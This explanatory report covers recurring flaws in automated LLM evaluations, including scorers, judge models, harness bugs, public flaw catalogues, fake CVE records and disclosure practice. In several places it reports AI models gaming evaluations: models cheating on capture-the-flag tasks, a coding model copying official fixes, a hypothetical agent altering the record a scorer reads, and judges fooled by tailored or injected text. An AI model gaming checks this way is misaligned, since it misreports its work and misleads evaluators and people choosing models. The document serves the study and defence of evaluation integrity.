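# Recurring vulnerabilities in LLM evaluation frameworks and judge models

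## What an automated evaluation consists of and how it can go wrong

An automated evaluation is a test of an AI model in which software decides whether each answer counts as correct. Developers, buyers and governments use these tests to measure how well language models answer questions, write code, or act as agents, which use tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps to finish a job. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of tasks solved. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends the method because one set of rules can consistently grade thousands of answers from many models. It also warns that automation tends to steer evaluators towards what a machine can score, which may not be what they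 wanted to know.

A benchmark supplies the tasks, the reference answers (stored correct answers or solutions) and the rule for success. An evaluation framework, or harness, is the software that loads the tasks, runs a model on them, scores the results and reports a total. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, points out that a sound benchmark still gives unreliable scores if the software around it is fragile. A fault in a harness is easy to miss because it may show up only as a small shift in an average.

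### One task from file to published number

The documentation for *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains a small example with all the parts of an automated evaluation. In this "capture the flag" exercise, an agent searches a practice computer system for a hidden string of text, the flag.

The task file holds the instructions and the flag, which serves as the reference answer. The framework reads the file, starts a container (a sealed-off working environment) and sends the instructions to the model. The model reasons, issues a command and reads the output, repeating these steps until it submits an answer. If the answer is wrong, the model may try again, up to three attempts in total. A scorer, or grader, then checks whether the flag appears anywhere in the submission and records a success or a failure. After the last task, the framework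 averages the results into an accuracy and calculates a standard error, which estimates how much the accuracy could vary by chance. Someone then reports the accuracy in a table or an announcement.

Choices along this chain, such as the number of attempts and how they are counted, change the final score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries and so has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three tries. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A developer could truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent, so readers need to know the counting rule to interpret the score.

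Other choices are less visible. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*, task files for lm-evaluation-harness, another open-source framework, can set whether scoring ignores capital letters and punctuation, and when a model has answered the same item several times, the framework keeps the first answer by default. An agent's score also depends partly on its scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop and passes its commands to the tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that the same model may have materially different abilities when different companies serve it, for example because one of them runs it at lower numerical precision. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined can attach a measure of uncertainty to a score.

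### Four kinds of scorer

A string match compares the text of an answer with the reference answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* describes Inspect's versions, which range from a strict one that accepts only a complete match to a loose one that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the output. String matches are fast, cheap and repeatable, but a scorer that looks for the answer in a fixed pattern can reject a correct answer because the model phrased it differently. A loose match can accept a wrong answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to guard against answers that list every possibility and answers that contain the right words with a "not" in front.

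For code, evaluators usually run a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, counts a repair as successful if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. The verdict is objective but covers only the behaviour the tests exercise.

A state-checking script inspects the working environment after the agent has stopped. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the script checks whether the reservation exists in the database. This protects against false reports, provided that the agent cannot write a convincing reservation into the database without booking the flight.

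Many tasks have no single correct text, test or end state. For these, evaluators use a judge model, a language model that reads the answer and scores it against written guidance. Older automatic measures counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) explains that these measures often agreed poorly with human opinion on complex or creative work, and that human graders were too expensive to use at scale. Judge models came into use for these reasons, but they have known biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers from models similar to themselves. The preference for similar models is a particular concern in Inspect, where the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a different judge.

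### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In pointwise judging, the judge model reads one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 7. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging costs more, since scoring N answers takes N judgements while comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2. Ten answers need 45 comparisons, or 90 if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders to cancel out a preference for one position. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging agrees better with humans because each answer gives the judge something to compare the other against.

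Pairwise comparison also magnifies differences that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and asked again. Across four judge models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under pointwise scoring. They also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. Pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, while pairwise judgments tied in 2% to 7%. The judges were older Llama and Qwen models, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

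*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes, however, that pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to adversarial answers, meaning answers written to fool the judge. An evaluator who expects both confident-sounding answers and deliberate attacks therefore cannot solve both problems by choosing a scoring format.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Inferring ability from a score requires two conditions, which Zhu and colleagues call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the system did the task.

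Task validity fails in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline customers ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outcome validity fails in SWE-bench Verified when the tests miss a case that an incorrect repair gets wrong, so the repair passes. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

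Both definitions use "if and only if", so an evaluation can also go wrong by giving a score that is too low. On a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the designers had planned, but the scorer recorded a failure.

### Four ways to the same wrong score

Suppose an agent that handles refund requests has a true success rate of 60%. An evaluator runs it once on each of 100 tasks and publishes a score of 70%.

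The agent may have been lucky. Models behave differently from run to run, and if every task has the same 60% chance of success, about one run in forty will produce 70 successes or more. This is random error, not a fault in the tasks or the scorer, and more runs would bring the average back towards 60%. A judge model adds its own random variation, so *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats each verdict as a random outcome that depends on the judge, its prompt, its settings and the order of the answers.

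Suppose the agent completed 60 of the 100 tasks, but a judge model also passed ten of the failures because the agent's closing messages were confidently worded. This is a systematic bias, an error in the same direction every time. Repeating the evaluation would make the 70% score more precise but would not bring it closer to the true 60%.

The harness could also have a bug. Suppose the agent crashed on 14 of the failed tasks and the harness dropped those tasks from the count. It would then report 60 successes out of 86, or 70%, instead of 60 out of 100. The programmers did not intend this, and none of the individual verdicts is wrong.

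The last possibility is an exploit, which means using a flaw to raise the score without doing the task. The agent could not complete 40 of the refunds, but for ten of those it changed the record the scorer reads, so the money appeared to have been sent.

The published figure is the same in every case, but a different check exposes each cause. Evaluators can detect luck by repeating runs, bias by having humans grade a sample, tasks dropped because of crashes by counting the scored tasks, and altered records by reading the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did). Better statistics mainly help with luck. NIST, the US standards institute, has used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can often estimate uncertainty more precisely, but a narrower margin of error does not correct a biased score.

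One category can also turn into another. A judge's preference for assertive prose is a bias, but Tripathi and colleagues show that a model can write in that style to climb a leaderboard, which makes the preference an exploit as well. Biases, faults and exploits all involve a vulnerability, which is a property of the evaluation that lets a score be wrong in a repeatable way.

### Who causes a wrong score

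Evaluation errors are often unintentional. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer was rejecting "96.12" where the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after repairs, but Anthropic switched to a less restrictive scaffold at the same time, so bad grading does not account for the whole 53-point increase.

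A model can also undermine an evaluation through reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the intended task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of a US government evaluation centre within NIST, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. Whether the model "knew" better is irrelevant to this definition because, NIST explains, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement either way. The UK AI Security Institute puts more weight on rules and counts actions that are out of scope or forbidden by the rules. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks and that all of them had cheated to some degree.

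Developers have a motive as well, since a high rank attracts customers and investors. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench when it released the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, report that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's version history. The developer got credit for these answers, whether or not anyone there had noticed the copying. Without them, the score would have been about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

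Finally, an outsider may interfere with the evaluation. The material a judge model reads can include web pages or documents that a third party wrote, and text in them may work as an instruction to the judge, a technique known as prompt injection. Silva and colleagues list susceptibility to adversarial attack among the open problems of judge models.

### What depends on the scores

People use evaluation scores to choose models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement as one of the decisions that evaluation reports inform, and Anthropic says that teams with their own evaluations can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks of testing. Wrong scores make comparisons between models unfair. If one model exploits a loophole and another does the work as the evaluator intended, the second may rank lower.

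They also bear on whether a developer releases a model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 that regulators increasingly want independent tests before deployment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally valid, and their results to hold outside the test.

Scoring flaws have the widest consequences in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A flaw that would have given an evaluator one wrong number now trains the model to repeat the behaviour that triggered it. A biased judge model has the same effect when its preferences serve as the training signal. Wang and colleagues warn that models carry the strategies they learn this way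 into settings where nobody has checked them. The next evaluation is one of those settings, and NIST notes that evaluators must account for models that may have learned to hack rewards before the test begins.

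## Looking up known flaws in public catalogues

Before inspecting an evaluation, it is worth checking whether someone has already found a way to break it. No single catalogue covers the flaws of evaluation frameworks and judge models. Known cases are spread across databases of AI security research, registers of software faults, lists that research teams compile for their own use, and the issue pages of individual benchmarks. These sources have very different rules for accepting entries. One requires a person to approve every entry, but in July 2026 someone got dozens of nonexistent flaws listed in another because nobody in the process had to check that they were real.

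### Catalogues of published research

The most direct place to search is the *LLM Security Database* run by Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for testing AI applications. Its 985 entries summarise published security research on 1,119 models. New papers go into a queue, and a person must review and approve each entry before it appears. Promptfoo treats all measurements as "research-reported" unless an entry states that someone has verified them independently, so approval does not mean that Promptfoo has repeated the experiment. Promptfoo also warns that recent papers may be missing.

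Judge models are a small part of what the database covers. Other entries cover topics such as private data in scanned documents and users who share a graphics processor. Searching for "judge", "benchmark" or "evaluation" is therefore more useful than browsing. Each entry also links to related ones.

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo announced that they had agreed to sell the company, which they founded in 2024, and its code page now describes it as part of OpenAI. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI therefore controls what goes into a database that covers its own models. There is no visible sign of favouritism, since recent entries list GPT-5.5 alongside Anthropic and Google models among those that researchers attacked. Still, anyone checking an evaluation that tests an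 OpenAI model or uses one as the judge has a reason to search elsewhere too.

A literature review is another kind of catalogue, and its contents depend on its selection rules. For *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues searched five academic databases for the phrase "LLM-as-a-Judge" together with words such as "security", "privacy" and "reliability". They looked at 863 works and kept 45, eight of which describe attacks on a judge model. Most of the others use a judge as a tool for a security task, such as classifying malware, or study how reliable judges are.

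The review generally included only papers from top-quartile journals or highly ranked conferences. It also included a few preprints, but only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. Because these rules filter by reputation, a sound attack by little-known researchers would be left out until a prestigious venue published it, while a famous author's preprint could get in without anyone having repeated the work. Summaries can also introduce errors. For one paper on poisoned judges, the review reports the share of toxic prompts misclassified as 89% in its table and 83.9% in its text. These may be two different measurements, but a reader has to check the original paper to know.

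People were collecting such cases before judge models existed. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, merged several scattered lists into one, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective while failing to do what the designer intended. Krakovna included only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions, and invited readers to submit more examples through a form. Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, so the list is of little use for looking up a current benchmark. It is more useful as a source of ideas about what to test, because exploiting a badly written scorer is much like exploiting a badly written reward function.

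### Registers of software faults

Evaluation frameworks are software, so their security flaws can be listed in the worldwide register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme, and several hundred companies, software projects and public bodies serve as numbering authorities that assign each record's identifier. NIST maintains the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds information to the records, such as the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10.

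The register's main purpose is to give every flaw one name. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security made this point at an online forum, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), arguing that growth in the number of records is no reason for panic. However, NIST now adds less information to the records, and no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST would also move its backlog of unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", except for flaws that attackers are known to have used.

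Few scoring flaws will get a CVE number. Under its security policy, for example, Promptfoo usually requests one when untrusted input can run code on the user's machine, when secrets leak, or when someone tampers with the published software. A scorer that gives full marks for a wrong answer meets none of these conditions. The policy also describes the tool as a "local eval runner, not a sandbox for adversarial eval content", and leaves users responsible for isolating the models they test. If a CVE search finds nothing, nobody has registered a security hole in the framework, but its scores could still be wrong.

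The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, tries to cover AI failures that do not fit the CVE format. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which records one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. In an example from AVID's older documentation, two reports support a single vulnerability record on gender bias in the language model BERT, each measuring the bias in a different setting.

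AVID sorts reports into four types by the amount of quantitative evidence. An Issue is a qualitative judgement based on one or a handful of samples. An Advisory is also qualitative but draws on several incidents. A Measurement has data and a metric, and a Detection is a Measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test for being critical. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database has paused adding vulnerability records because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

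Most reports reach AVID through software connectors. One imports results from garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model many kinds of hostile prompt. Another reads the log files of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, and copies the model's details, the scorer's results and the source of the data. Majumdar and Raj report in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* that the 2026 release had more than 700 reports before these were added. A further connector uses an AI agent to draft a complete report from a single web address. Majumdar's announcement mentions no step at which a second person reproduces a finding.

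The Inspect connector passes on the scorer's results as they are, so a faulty scorer's mistakes enter AVID as a Measurement of the model, with data and a metric attached. The four report types describe how much evidence a report contains about a model, but they don't indicate whether the tool that produced the evidence is reliable.

AVID has two uses for someone checking an evaluation. It gathers CVE records for tools that evaluators use, including MLflow, Lunary and Microsoft's Promptflow, though these concern problems such as access rights and denial of service. It also records how individual models respond to hidden instructions. One set of garak results covers Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a Chinese open-weight model, and includes tests with instructions hidden in a report, a résumé or a text for translation. An evaluator who plans to use that model as a judge will give it this kind of material.

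### Benchmark ratings and a list of fifty issues

Stanford's BetterBench is a regularly updated database that rates AI benchmarks on their design and usability, explains each criterion, and accepts suggestions from users. A low design score is a good reason to look more closely at a benchmark. But the criteria are BetterBench's own, and a high rating is no evidence that anyone has tried to cheat the scorer.

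A team at Berkeley compiled a list that comes much closer to what an evaluator needs. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes how the team collected 50 known issues from public GitHub pages and research papers. The issues are in three benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks for agents), SWE-bench, and KernelBench (code for graphics processors). The team used the list to develop two detectors for flaws in evaluation code. One uses a language model to compare a task's requirements with what its tests check. The other analyses the code's structure and data flow without a language model. After the team repeatedly improved them, the detectors found all 50 issues.

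That result reveals little about how well the detectors would find other flaws, because the team kept changing them until they missed nothing. Any detector developed this way ends with a perfect score, even one that contains a separate rule for each known issue. If a detector had instead found 50 out of 50 in a fresh sample, its true detection rate would very probably be above 94%, since a detector with a 94% rate would find all 50 less than one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The team also gives no false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every line of code would find all 50 known issues too.

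A fairer test would hold out part of the list. For example, the team could have developed the detectors on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, then run them once on KernelBench. The list is rather short for this, since even finding all of 15 unseen issues would only support a detection rate of about 82% or more. The list also contains only flaws that people had already noticed, which are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

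There is better evidence that the detectors work outside the list. The wider system they belong to produced 45 working exploits across 13 benchmarks, which shows that it can find flaws human reviewers had missed. But the exploits don't indicate how many flaws the system missed, so a clean result from the detectors is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Tracing one entry to its paper

A database entry summarizes its source and can introduce errors. According to Promptfoo's entry *LLM Relevance Score Inflation*, judge models that grade search engines give inflated scores to systems that use a language model to rank their results, and these scores "fail to correlate with actual human judgments". The entry marks the finding as paper-reported, documents no independent reproduction and gives no severity rating. Its source is Clarke and Dietz's 2024 paper, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment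 Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Al Masoud and colleagues' 45 papers do not include it, perhaps because search specialists use the term "relevance assessment" where others say "LLM-as-a-Judge".

The paper is about TREC, NIST's long-running series of tests for search systems. In one of the 2024 tests, each system had to find and rank 100 passages for each of 301 queries. A judge tool called Umbrela graded the passages, and human assessors also graded those for 27 of the queries. Umbrela's developers compared the system rankings based on its grades with those based on the human grades, and concluded that the tool could replace human assessors.

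Their argument rested on Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. If C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D)/(C + D). A τ of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal. The rankings from Umbrela and the human assessors had a τ of 0.89.

Clarke and Dietz checked this figure and broadly confirmed it. They also noticed that very weak systems, which any judge would put at the bottom, had raised it somewhat. Without the lowest 15 of the 75 systems, τ was 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair of systems in four. That matters because a researcher normally wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

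Clarke's team also entered a system called uwc1, which it had designed to score highly with the judge. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from earlier research, then had the model compare the best ones in pairs and submitted the resulting order. uwc1 ranked 5th by Umbrela's grades but 28th by the human assessors' grades. The evaluation had wrongly assumed that the ranking being graded was independent of a judgement much like Umbrela's own.

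Clarke and Dietz also ran a simulation in which they reordered every submitted ranking by Umbrela's grades and scored the results with the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. With human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five systems, τ fell to −0.40, meaning the judge and the humans ordered seven of the ten pairs differently.

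Promptfoo's entry reports these numbers correctly but differs from the paper in three places. It describes uwc2, a second system from the same team, as "artificially boosted". For uwc2, the team used a language model to reorder the results of a standard system. This raised the system from 7th to 3rd place with Umbrela's grades and from 9th to 4th with human grades, so the improvement was real. The entry also lists GPT-3.5 among the models the paper evaluated, although Clarke and Dietz mention it only when describing someone else's earlier study. The entry's phrase "fail to correlate" is too strong, since τ across the top 60 systems was still 0.63 in the simulation.

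As the case of uwc2 illustrates, ranking with a language model is a legitimate technique that often improves search results. In the simulation, reordering by Umbrela's grades consistently raised the scores that human assessors gave. The problem arises when the same kind of judgement both produces the ranking and grades it, because the score can no longer distinguish a better system from one that has copied the judge's preferences. Umbrela ranked uwc1 5th and uwc2 3rd, and only the human grades showed that one was good and the other mediocre.

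The evidence is narrower than the catalogue entry, which lists judge-based evaluation frameworks in general as affected. Clarke and Dietz studied one judge tool in one year's test. The contrast between 5th and 28th place comes from a single deliberate submission and 27 queries, without error bars, and was reported by the people who built the submission. There is no record of an independent team repeating the attack on Umbrela or any other judge.

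The other half of the dispute is whether judge models and reference judgments rank ordinary search systems alike. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that, on Brazilian Portuguese collections, they gave similar rankings on three measures but not on two others. This does not show what happens when a competitor deliberately tries to get high scores from the judge, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result for uwc1.

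### A ladder of verification

Known flaws differ widely in how much evidence supports them, so it helps to sort them by how far they have been verified. A flaw is *reported* when someone has published it with evidence, *confirmed* when the maintainers of the evaluation have examined it and agree, and *reproduced* when people who had no part in the discovery have obtained the same effect. The flaw's effect is *measured* when someone has worked out how much it changed published scores.

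The last step, measuring a flaw's effect on published scores, is the one leaderboard readers care about, but it is often missing. A proof of concept may show that an agent could score 100% without doing any work, even though no published score was obtained that way. The effect is known for IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that copied official fixes on SWE-bench. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* gives its corrected score as 76.2%, about five points below the developer's claim. Removing every copied answer would have lowered the score by about 20 points, so the model could probably solve many of those tasks without copying.

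| Catalogue | Who admits an entry | What a typical entry has behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | A human reviewer | Reported in a paper |
| Al Masoud and colleagues | The reviewers, by venue or citations | Reported, usually after peer review |
| *Specification gaming examples in AI* | Krakovna, partly from readers' submissions | Reported |
| AVID | AVID, largely through connectors | Reported, with data if it is a Measurement or Detection |
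| CVE records | A numbering authority | Confirmed if the software's own maintainers assigned the number; otherwise perhaps only asserted |
| *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, list of 50 | The Berkeley team | Reported; confirmed where maintainers accepted the issue |
| BetterBench | BetterBench's assessors | A rating of the benchmark, with no particular flaw to verify |

No catalogue in the table requires reproduction by outsiders, and none routinely measures the effect on published scores. A step can also be skipped for an individual flaw. The uwc1 result, for example, has a measured effect on an official ranking but no documented reproduction. An evaluator should therefore note which of the four steps someone has completed for a given flaw. A flaw that has only been reported still deserves an hour's test on the evaluation in question, but it is not reason enough to throw out a published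 score.

### How false entries get into a register

In the last week of July 2026, a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories about SQLite, a database engine built into a vast number of programs, and about two smaller projects. Many received CVE numbers. The National Vulnerability Database marked some as critical, and a team at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed. Red Hat, a software company, briefly gave one the maximum severity of 10. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre also passed on the warning, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*.

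The flaw did not exist. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm JFrog checked the account's 55 advisories and concluded that 54 were fabrications and the other contained a real bug with unreliable details. The researchers downloaded the exact versions of SQLite that the advisories named, compared the claims with the source code, built the software in isolated containers, and ran each proof of concept with a tool that detects memory errors. One advisory blamed a function that SQLite's developers had not yet written when they released the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. Of the six proofs of concept that Berger discusses in detail, three ran normally and three failed because their input was malformed.

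Berger also ran the texts through an AI detector, which classified them as machine-written. This is the weakest evidence, because such detectors make mistakes and a machine-written report can describe a real flaw. The missing functions and the line numbers past the end of the file are enough to discredit the reports without the detector result.

Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, complained on the project's forum that MITRE had accepted the claims without validation but demanded extensive validation before removing them. Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, adds that MITRE never contacted the developers. MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, most numbering authorities trust people to report flaws in other people's software honestly, since the authorities often have neither the money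 nor the equipment to test a report. NIST's specialists used to catch some errors later, but the volume of submissions overwhelmed them in early 2024. The backlog had reached more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*.

The CVE Program happened to hold its forum on AI-assisted discovery on 30 July, while the false records were still in circulation. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. In a poll, participants complained of duplicate reports, inflated severity scores, and references to files and functions that do not exist. Some said that the volume of reports had grown tenfold or more. Several said that obviously bad submissions were becoming rarer and that reports now often looked professional even when they were wrong. A minority found that AI-assisted reports had improved and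 included better proofs of concept. The organisers treated the poll as a trial run, and its respondents had chosen to attend a meeting about this problem, so the poll is better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of their frequency.

A proof of concept attached to a report does not guarantee that the report is valid either. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes the work of VulnCheck, a company that had reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August. Fakes written with AI have become common for prominent flaws, but VulnCheck most often rejected GitHub repositories because they contained no exploit code.

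Catalogues of evaluation flaws face the same imbalance, because writing a plausible entry now takes almost no effort while testing one takes as much as ever. The errors in Promptfoo's entry on relevance scores are mild by comparison, since the paper exists and the main numbers match. But they remained after a human approved the entry, and AVID's connector for drafting a report from one web address makes it easier to produce such entries in bulk. Berger's first checks take only minutes and work just as well for benchmarks. A reader can check whether the file, task and version in the entry exist, and whether the maintainers mention the flaw anywhere.

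### What a new entry should contain

Speakers at the CVE forum asked for short reports with just enough detail to understand and reproduce the problem, plus a test and, if possible, a proposed fix. An entry for an evaluation flaw also needs other details, because a score depends on more than the code.

- **Version.** The release of the benchmark and of the framework, and for a judge model its exact version, prompt and settings. A flaw in a judge may vanish or appear when a provider updates the model.
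- **Conditions.** What the tested system could read, change or influence, and whether the official rules allowed it.
- **Proof of concept.** A demonstration that runs under those rules, with an unmodified run for comparison.
- **Effect.** The score with and without the exploit and the number of tasks it affects. If any published scores have changed, the entry should give the old and new figures.
- **Fix.** The change that closes the flaw, and the result of running the proof of concept again afterwards.

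The entry should also state who has verified the flaw, using something like the ladder's four steps. Clarke and Dietz's finding would cover most of these points, since they identify the test, explain how they built uwc1 and give its rank with both sets of grades. It lacks a tested fix. Promptfoo's entry sensibly recommends keeping human assessors for the best systems and not using the same model for both ranking and grading, but the paper does not test either measure.

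### Telling the maintainers

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to a program's maintainers and give them time to fix it. Promptfoo's policy for its own software is to delay disclosure until a fix or mitigation is available or the two sides agree on a date, which they reset if the fix takes longer than expected. Scoring flaws seldom have a numbering authority to pass on the report, so the finder has to contact the benchmark's maintainers directly. The maintainers can then run the proof of concept, confirm or dispute the flaw, and release a fix under a new version number. They should also mark scores from the old version, since these remain in papers and on leaderboards after the code changes.

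While a scoring flaw stays secret, people keep choosing models by scores that may be wrong, and a developer who has found the flaw independently keeps the advantage. In ordinary software security, by contrast, secrecy can protect users: those running a database engine with an undisclosed hole are somewhat safer because fewer attackers know about it. These are reasons for a short private period with a fixed date for disclosing scoring flaws. Some benchmarks are research projects that nobody maintains any longer, so the finder can only publish a warning.

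Opinions differ more on whether to publish a working exploit. The argument for publishing is that others can run it. The false SQLite records were discredited within days, partly because their proofs of concept were public and did nothing. A vague description would have been harder to refute. Maintainers of similar benchmarks can also use a public exploit to test their own code, and it can serve as a permanent check that an old flaw has not returned. The Berkeley team released its tools openly and printed exploit code, arguing that reviewers had missed the flaws because nobody had looked for them.

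However, a working exploit lets anyone inflate a score without understanding the flaw. It may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then use it without any human intending them to. But keeping the details of an evaluation secret offers only limited protection. Clarke and Dietz point out that a competitor who knows neither a judge's prompt nor its underlying model can approximate both well enough to exploit the judge. Some flaws are also so simple that a one-sentence description is as useful to an attacker as the code.

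A reasonable compromise is to publish the description, the affected versions and the size of the effect as soon as the private period ends, but at first to share the working exploit only with the maintainers and people who want to reproduce the result. Once a repaired version is in use, there is little reason to withhold the exploit. If no repair comes, the description and the measured effect are enough to warn readers not to rely on the score.

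## Checking the evaluation software for ordinary faults

Catalogues cover flaws that someone thought worth writing up, but ordinary software faults often appear only on a project's own issue page, where users report problems that maintainers may or may not fix. Zhao and colleagues went through these pages in bulk for their study of evaluation harnesses, and they seem to be the first to do so.

### What users report

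The team began with 45 harnesses from a community-run list of machine-learning tools. It then searched GitHub for more with 25 phrases that such projects use to describe themselves, such as "evaluation library". A project qualified if its main purpose was to evaluate models, it had at least 500 GitHub stars, and it had been active within the past year. 57 harnesses qualified, with a total of 19,638 issues by 6 January 2026.

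An issue can be a bug report, a feature request or a question. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand, recording where in the evaluation each problem arose and what caused it. They wrote instructions for a classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and refined them until its labels closely matched their own. The classifier then labelled the rest. In all, 16,560 issues were about running an evaluation.

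The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of issues on which two labellers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The classifier scored 0.93 for the stage and 0.87 for the cause when compared with the labels the two humans agreed on. It may have done somewhat worse on the remaining issues, which the researchers had not used to refine it. The two humans scored only 0.76 on causes before discussing their differences, so another pair of researchers might have labelled some causes differently.

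The study divides an evaluation into five stages: installing the software and setting up access; specifying the model, data and judge; running the model; scoring its output; and reporting. The second stage, where a harness depends most on things its developers don't control, accounts for 41.4% of the issues. Nearly half of the problems with setting up a model involved remote services, for example a failed login or a changed address. About three quarters of the problems with test inputs concerned stored benchmark data.

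| Root cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing, incomplete or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state | 17.2% |
| Wrong calculation in a metric, scorer or average | 8.3% |
| Change or outage in outside software or services | 7.6% |
| Setting that is missing, has a bad default or fails to take effect | 7.0% |
| Unsupported platform, Python version or hardware | 5.2% |
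| Design that blocks a needed change | 3.3% |
| Components that disagree about data formats | 3.0% |
| Poor handling of memory, processors or connections | 2.9% |

Only about 1,370 issues describe code that ran but calculated the wrong thing. Such faults may be more common than that, because people file issues only for problems they notice, and a wrong score is easier to miss than a crash. For example, lm-evaluation-harness once gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user discovered the bug only by comparing the scores with published ones, and might have missed it if it had added just three points.

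The counts also give a spelling mistake in the manual the same weight as a fault that reorders a leaderboard. Popular projects attract more reports, and people who can't install a harness don't get to discover that its scorer is wrong. Only five of the 57 harnesses can warn users when a score drops between runs, so many faults that affect scores probably go unreported.

### Correct answers marked wrong

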